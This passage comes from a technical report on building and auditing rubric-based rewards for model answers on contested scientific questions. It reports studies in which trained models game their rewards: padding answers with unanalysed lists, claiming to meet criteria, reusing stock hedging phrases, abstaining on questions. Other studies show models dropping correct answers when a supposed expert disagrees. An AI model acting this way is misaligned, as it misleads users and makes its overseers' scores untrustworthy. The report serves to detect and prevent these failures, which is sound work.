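Several of these methods need a model that predicts how different people would rate an answer. Li and colleagues' reward, for example, depends entirely on simulated ratings. Developers might choose a reasoning model for this, because such models do well on hard problems. Reasoning models learn mostly from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

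*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models of the same size, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models had to predict what share of people would label a post as hate speech, see a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot answer to another. On the cases where people disagreed most, the reasoning models did better than the chat models in only 18 per cent of the comparisons. Making them reason for longer did not reliably help. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem.

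Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model gave different predictions. In 85 per cent, the reasoning model focused on the written guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat model gave more weight to differences in people's backgrounds. This fits the idea that training a model on tasks with one right answer makes it treat other tasks as if they had one too, although 40 cases cannot prove it.

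Neither kind of model did well. Without examples to guide them, the reasoning models' predictions for the most divided cases were off by 22 to 26 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. The chat models were off by 19 to 24 points when they reasoned step by step. A program that always predicted an even split would have been off by at most 17 points, because Ni and colleagues had selected cases in which the minority was between a third and a half of the raters. (The models did not know this.)

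Two much smaller models, trained on thousands of human labels, came closer to human judgments than the best large model on four of the five datasets of divided cases. But on a random sample of chatbot preferences, they could barely predict which answers people would disagree about. None of the datasets concerned disputed scientific questions, so a developer who wants to simulate both camps in the minimum wage debate would first need real votes from each to test the simulation.

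## Training on the reward and auditing the result

A developer who has followed the steps so far has three scores for each answer: one for its report of the evidence, one for its stated uncertainty and one for its treatment of minority positions. The developer has to combine these into a single number for training. Training may then raise that number without improving the answers, so the developer also needs tests that would reveal this.

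### Joining the scores

The usual method is to reward an answer by a weighted average of its scores. The alternative is to set a minimum for each score and give no reward to an answer that falls below any minimum.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and count equally, and the required minimum is 0.5. One answer about the minimum wage reports the studies in detail but omits the argument that employers with the power to hold wages down can absorb a rise. A plainer answer covers everything adequately. An empty answer says only that both sides make serious points and that nobody can be sure.

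| Answer | Evidence | Uncertainty | Minority positions | Average | With a minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but one-sided | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Empty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 |

The one-sided answer scores highest on the average, with the empty answer only just behind the plain one. The plain answer scores highest on the minimum. If the three start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.1, training on the average would make the one-sided answer about 45 per cent likely, the plain one 32 per cent and the empty one 23 per cent. Training on the minimum would make the plain answer more than 99 per cent likely.

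*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. The reward was a weighted sum of criteria, so the model could make up for an important omission by meeting easier criteria. Training raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set, which physicians had written to check whether a response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

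The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. The second score recovered to 34.9, and to 36.8 when they also rewrote each group and added a condition that would void it, such as delaying urgent care. Both figures are well below the untrained model's 54.1. A version in which the grader, a language model, read the whole list and gave one overall score did about equally well (36.7). The results are therefore stronger evidence against adding up separate points than for strict minimums. On contested questions, though, an overall score would let the grader's own beliefs influence the result more. The researchers' method also did slightly worse than the plain sum on a test of research questions, where broad coverage is part of the goal, as it is in a summary of evidence.

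*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a formula for setting minimum scores. It marks some criteria as essential and scores each from 0 to 1. The weighted sum counts only if every essential criterion scores at least 0.5 and no more than one scores below 1. Otherwise, the reward is zero. Even the plain answer in the table would receive zero reward under this rule, because all three of its scores are below 1. The rule suits narrow criteria that an answer either meets or misses, so a developer would have to loosen it for broad scores.

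Strict minimums can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and learn only from differences in reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that when all the criteria were merged into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of these sets. A developer could start with a low minimum and raise it during training, or give failing answers a fifth of their average instead of zero. With the second option, the one-sided answer in the example would earn 0.14 and the plain one would still earn 0.67.

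Giving criteria equal weights does not guarantee them equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a grader may separate good from bad answers by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another. If scores for minority positions range only from 0.5 to 0.7, while scores for evidence range from 0 to 1, the minority score has a fifth of the intended influence. The developer should check the spread of each score before choosing weights.

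The minimum for minority positions should apply only to questions classed as leaning or contested. If it applied to the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer, a model could earn a reward only by presenting doubts about the link as credible.

### Rewards that an answer has not earned

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using written criteria and a capable grader. Three frontier models then compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were given the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

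They attribute this to the criteria they analysed, in which 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6 per cent depended on the answer being correct or free of some fault. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not train another model on better-balanced criteria. In the red-meat list, 10 of the 28 points at stake are deductions, which should help.

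Comparing judges with and without the criteria is an easy way to spot signs of any of the problems below. It can't show which judge is right on a contested question, because a judge without the criteria may score the more confident answer higher.

Length is the easiest problem to see. Answers grow during training, and the number of false claims grows with them. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting the trained model's answers by 42 per cent raised the physicians' score only from 26.0 to 27.1. The model had learned to list things, and the shorter answers were still lists. Before training, the researchers had edited the model's answers to see which changes raised the reward. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can repeat this test on the red-meat criteria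 in an afternoon. If deleting the main finding lowers the reward by less than adding a stray fact raises it, the points need changing. A criterion requiring the main finding to appear in the opening sentences would also help.

Stock phrases such as "experts on both sides raise important concerns" fit any dispute. They can be recognised when the same sentence turns up in answers about meat, wages and cold fusion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a related trick, in which answers earned credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the criteria. At one stage of training, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2 per cent of cases, so the criteria no longer distinguished between them. The remedy was to have the grader quote the passage that met each criterion, and to remove the credit if the passage was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. For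 minority positions, the quoted passage should contain an argument specific to that dispute.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes another defence against templates. At each training step, the developer drops a random share of the criteria and scores all answers to a question on the rest, so that a fixed formula earns reward less reliably. On a contested question, the remaining criteria could favour one side for that step. This would happen if the developer dropped the criterion about how similar the diets were in the meat trials but kept the one about the trials' results. The developer should therefore keep or drop balancing criteria together.

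A model may also learn to copy the evidence record's wording. Some copying is harmless, such as using the correct term "low certainty". The sign of harmful copying is an answer that repeats the record when the question has changed. For example, a model asked about giving up one serving of meat a week would still recite the figures for three. The remedy is to show the record only to the grader, reword it from time to time, and include questions that require the model to apply it. None of the studies above examined copying from a record, so this advice is untested.

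### Why settled questions must be in the mix

Blanket hedging is hard to detect in a training set made up only of contested questions, because doubt is nearly always appropriate there. Settled questions expose it. Suppose that half of the claims in a training set warrant 98 per cent confidence and half warrant 60 per cent. A model that always says 79 per cent is 19 points out every time. Compared with a model that states the right figures, its expected Brier score is worse by

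½(0.98 − 0.79)² + ½(0.60 − 0.79)² = 0.036

A rule that only rewards doubt would not penalise the model for hedging. If every answer stating less than 90 per cent confidence earned a point, the model that always gives 79 per cent would get full marks, and the honest model would get half. A check of calibration alone would also miss the problem, because the hedging model's stated confidence matches the 79 per cent of claims that are true overall, which makes its calibration error zero.

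More generally, if a share w of the questions warrants 98 per cent and the rest warrant 60, the best fixed answer scores worse than the warranted answers by w(1 − w) × 0.38². This gap is zero when no questions are settled, 0.013 when one in ten is, and largest when the two kinds are equally common. Because the Brier score needs known outcomes, the 60 per cent half must be forecasts that have since resolved or questions that have answers but are hard for the model.

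The settled questions should resemble the contested ones. If every question about diet in the training set is contested and every settled question is about capital cities, the model can learn to hedge whenever food comes up. The developer can reduce this risk by taking settled questions from the disputed topics, such as whether most published American estimates of the minimum wage's effect on employment are negative, and by adding questions that the public disputes but experts do not. The developer can then compare how often the model hedges on settled and contested questions, since similar rates suggest that it hedges whether or not experts disagree.

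Some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained with confidence rewards refused to answer, which is the extreme form of hedging. Settled questions also expose this, because abstaining on them earns no reward for evidence.

### Reversing the framing

After training, the developer can repeat the test for sycophancy, which changes only the user's stated view, and can also reverse the question's wording, so that "Do higher minimum wages destroy jobs?" becomes "Are higher minimum wages harmless to jobs?" A second model, which doesn't see the question, lists each answer's factual claims about the direction, size and certainty of the findings and the split among experts. These claims should stay the same across all versions, though the tone may change with the user.

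Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, asked five open models 30 disputed questions, with and without a few one-sentence arguments for one side. When asked for a yes or no, gpt-oss-120b agreed with that side on 4 of the 30 questions without the arguments and on 18 with them. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 13. Arguments taken from another question had much less effect, so the models were responding to the content and not only to the user's apparent opinion.

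The questions were historical, political and religious, and models may respond differently to scientific ones. A model is also not always wrong to change its answer in response to an argument. The test is fairer if the developer uses only arguments already in the evidence record, because then nothing the user says should change the model's account of the evidence.

The models' answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When Cisneros-Velarde asked them to confirm a statement with yes or no ("This was bad. Right?"), nearly all the answers stayed neutral, whatever arguments came before. A developer who tested only that form would have found no problem, so an audit needs to test several forms.

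### Separating the source from the study

A model should give more weight to a large trial than to a small pilot study, but it should not give the same study much more weight because someone famous cites it. In practice, famous people tend to cite larger studies, so a test has to vary the size of the study and the fame of the person citing it separately.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested four models on 12 health claims. Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, then read a counter-claim and rated the original claim again. The counter-claim's source varied across four levels, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence varied across four levels, from a small pilot to a randomised trial at several sites. Agreement with clearly false claims hardly changed under any combination of source and evidence. Agreement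 with overstated and absolute claims shifted more, and when the evidence was weak, a more prestigious source alone produced a larger shift.

Their summary measure divides the shift by the source level multiplied by the evidence level, which makes it a poor guide to the fault a developer is looking for. The World Health Organization citing a pilot (4 × 1) and a Reddit user citing a large trial (1 × 4) have the same divisor, so a two-point shift counts as 0.5 in both cases. Comparing answers across all 16 combinations is more useful because it can show whether they shift mainly with the evidence level or the source level. Comparisons between models are also unreliable because each model wrote its own counter-claims.

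In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle it. The models answered, then reconsidered after being told, without a reason, that another assistant disagreed. The evidence stayed the same, and only the description of the other assistant changed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0 per cent of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9 per cent when it was described as a specialist. Disagreement from a supposed specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points.

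Changing an answer can also correct a mistake, so Tang and Lin worked out when revision raises accuracy. If a model is right with probability a, it must change wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as right ones. For a model that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, that means more than nine times as often. If it revises 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones, it fixes 20 mistakes and makes 45 new ones.

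In the cleanest comparison, the anonymous and the expert source gave the same two-sentence argument, yet the expert label raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the pooled increase was 2.0 points, so the effect may be shrinking. This comparison also works on contested questions, where nobody can classify reversals as right or wrong, because a label that adds no evidence should not change an answer's account of the studies.

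### Errors that lean one way

A model can pass all these tests and still favor the same side no matter who asks. To detect this bias, a developer needs many claims with known results, some of which support one side and some the other.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each giving the direction of an effect. They picked out 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different results. The published result matched the interventionists' expectation in 507 of these and the market supporters' in 371. They then gave twenty models the context of each study and had them predict the result.

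Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the true result suited interventionists. Average accuracy was 70.3 per cent on those results and 59.8 per cent on results that suited the other side. The gap was widest in health care, at 20.2 points, and almost absent in trade, at 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a slight gap in the opposite direction. Harder questions on one side could have produced the gap, so Lee and colleagues matched 352 findings from each side by subject and difficulty. The gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still showed it.

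Even with the matching, a model's gap in accuracy may come partly from sensible guessing. Results that suit interventionists make up 57.7 per cent of this collection, and someone who knew only that these results are more common would lean towards predicting them, and so do better on them. The models predicted such results 59.5 per cent of the time, which is 1.8 points more often than they occurred. That excess is a much smaller sign of bias than the 10.5-point gap in accuracy, and a developer should report both.

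The test also treats a single paper's finding as the "true" result. A model that predicts job losses from a minimum wage, when that paper found none, may be fairly summarizing the other studies. Before using the test on contested questions, the developer should replace single findings with claims about the whole literature, taken from evidence records.

### What the companies' own tests cover

The political bias tests that AI companies publish mostly measure whether a model treats two sides alike, not whether it describes the evidence correctly.

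OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts that cover 100 topics, each from five political slants ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults. The most relevant here is asymmetric coverage, which means stressing one perspective, or omitting others, where several legitimate ones exist. OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having the largest effect. The five slants are a good way to test whether a question's framing changes the answer. But an answer could cover both sides and get every number wrong without showing any of the five faults. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, where a poor choice of sources could distort a summary.

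Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. A grader checks whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is now less useful than the method.

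Equal treatment is a reasonable standard when two users ask for persuasive essays about values. But if they ask what research supports each side of a factual dispute, and one side has much better research, answers that present equally strong evidence would misrepresent the research. Some of Anthropic's paired prompts ask for an evaluation of the evidence. A developer could keep those pairs and grade each answer against a record of the evidence instead of against the other answer in the pair.

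Graders can also mistake a neutral tone for fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise, but graders can agree because they make the same mistake.

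*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's broader test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. Its 596 prompts cover 225 parts of the document, and two to three prompts for each part are too few to measure how a model handles factual disputes. For each prompt, the researchers wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the grader's instructions led to the same verdicts. A developer could copy this step to test the red-meat criteria, using answers whose faults are known beforehand.

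### Backtesting on questions that have since been resolved

A developer can also test a model on old disputes. The developer picks a question that was open at some past date, writes an evidence record using only what researchers had published by then, and has the model answer from that record. The developer then marks the answer against the record, and any forecast the model made against what happened later.

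Hormone therapy after the menopause is a good case. At the end of 1997, many doctors believed that it protected women against heart disease. Cohort studies had found roughly 35 to 50 per cent less coronary disease among women who took hormones, but these women also tended to be healthier and better off than non-users. Most of the studies concerned oestrogen alone, although many women were by then taking it with a second hormone, a progestin. A 1995 trial had found that hormones improved cholesterol levels, but it was too small to show whether they affected heart attack risk.

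A good answer from that record would be that hormones may lower the risk, that the difference could instead arise because healthier women chose to take them, and that no large trial had yet tested whether hormones lower the risk. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which also ran the low-fat diet trial, reported on 16,608 mostly healthy women. Those taking the combined hormones had 37 coronary events per 10,000 women each year, compared with 30 for those taking a placebo. Judged on the 1997 evidence, the good answer would still deserve full marks, and an answer that declared hormones harmful would not.

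The forecast needs separate treatment. Suppose the question in 1997 was whether the first large trial in healthy women would find a benefit, which it did not. A model that said 95 per cent would get a Brier penalty of 0.90, one that said 60 per cent would get 0.36, and one that always says 50 per cent would get 0.25. A single case proves little, because the model that always says 50 per cent does best here whatever the quality of its judgement. If similar findings held up in six cases out of ten, the average penalties would be 0.36, 0.24 and 0.25, and the model that said 60 per cent would do slightly better than the one that always says 50.

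Famous reversals are easy to remember, but a backtest made up of them would favour a model that predicts that every accepted view will be overturned. A developer could avoid this by including every question of a certain kind, such as all those about treatments that had a large trial under way on the chosen date.

The main danger is that the outcome is already in the model's training data. Any current model has been trained on many accounts of the 2002 result, and an instruction to reason as if it were 1997 will not remove their influence. One check is to ask for the forecast without the record. If it is just as good, the record did not contribute much. Another is to reverse the findings in the record, so that women taking hormones had more heart disease, and see whether the forecast changes. Disguising the treatment's name may help, but the remaining details can still identify a well-known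 case. Only questions resolved after the training data ends are safe, and medicine supplies few of them.

The person who writes the record has the same problem, because someone who knows the outcome will be tempted to give the healthier-women explanation more prominence than it had at the time. Copying the findings and caveats from reviews published before the cutoff date is safer.

### When a record must be revised

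Old cases also show when a record should have changed. In August 1998, a trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit from the combined hormones. That should have changed the entry on trials and lowered confidence in the claim, though it left open whether the hormones helped healthy women. The 2002 result should have changed the direction of the main finding. In 2004, a trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on heart disease, so the record needed separate entries for the two treatments.

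A record needs revision whenever new information would change one of its entries: the direction or size of a finding, its certainty, the reasons experts disagree, or how many hold each position. A large trial, a correction or a retraction can do this. An argument that defeats or revives a minority position may move the question between settled, leaning and contested. A new study that changes no entry needs only a dated note. Like the decision that a question is contested, the record needs an expiry date, so that someone checks for unreported changes. Fast-moving questions might need a review every few months, and old ones every few years.

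The audits can also prompt a revision of the record. The record, rather than the model, may be at fault if specialists on both sides keep objecting to the same criterion, or if judges who are given the criteria begin to disagree with judges who aren't about one question far more than about others.

Revising the document does not change the model, so until the next training run, the developer can supply the revised entry to the model whenever a user asks about the topic. The developer should note which entry each criterion depends on, to know which criteria to rewrite and which answers to mark again when an entry changes. The developer should also remove marks given under the old entry from the training data. Otherwise, a model trained in 2003 would still earn points for reporting that no large trial had tested hormone therapy.
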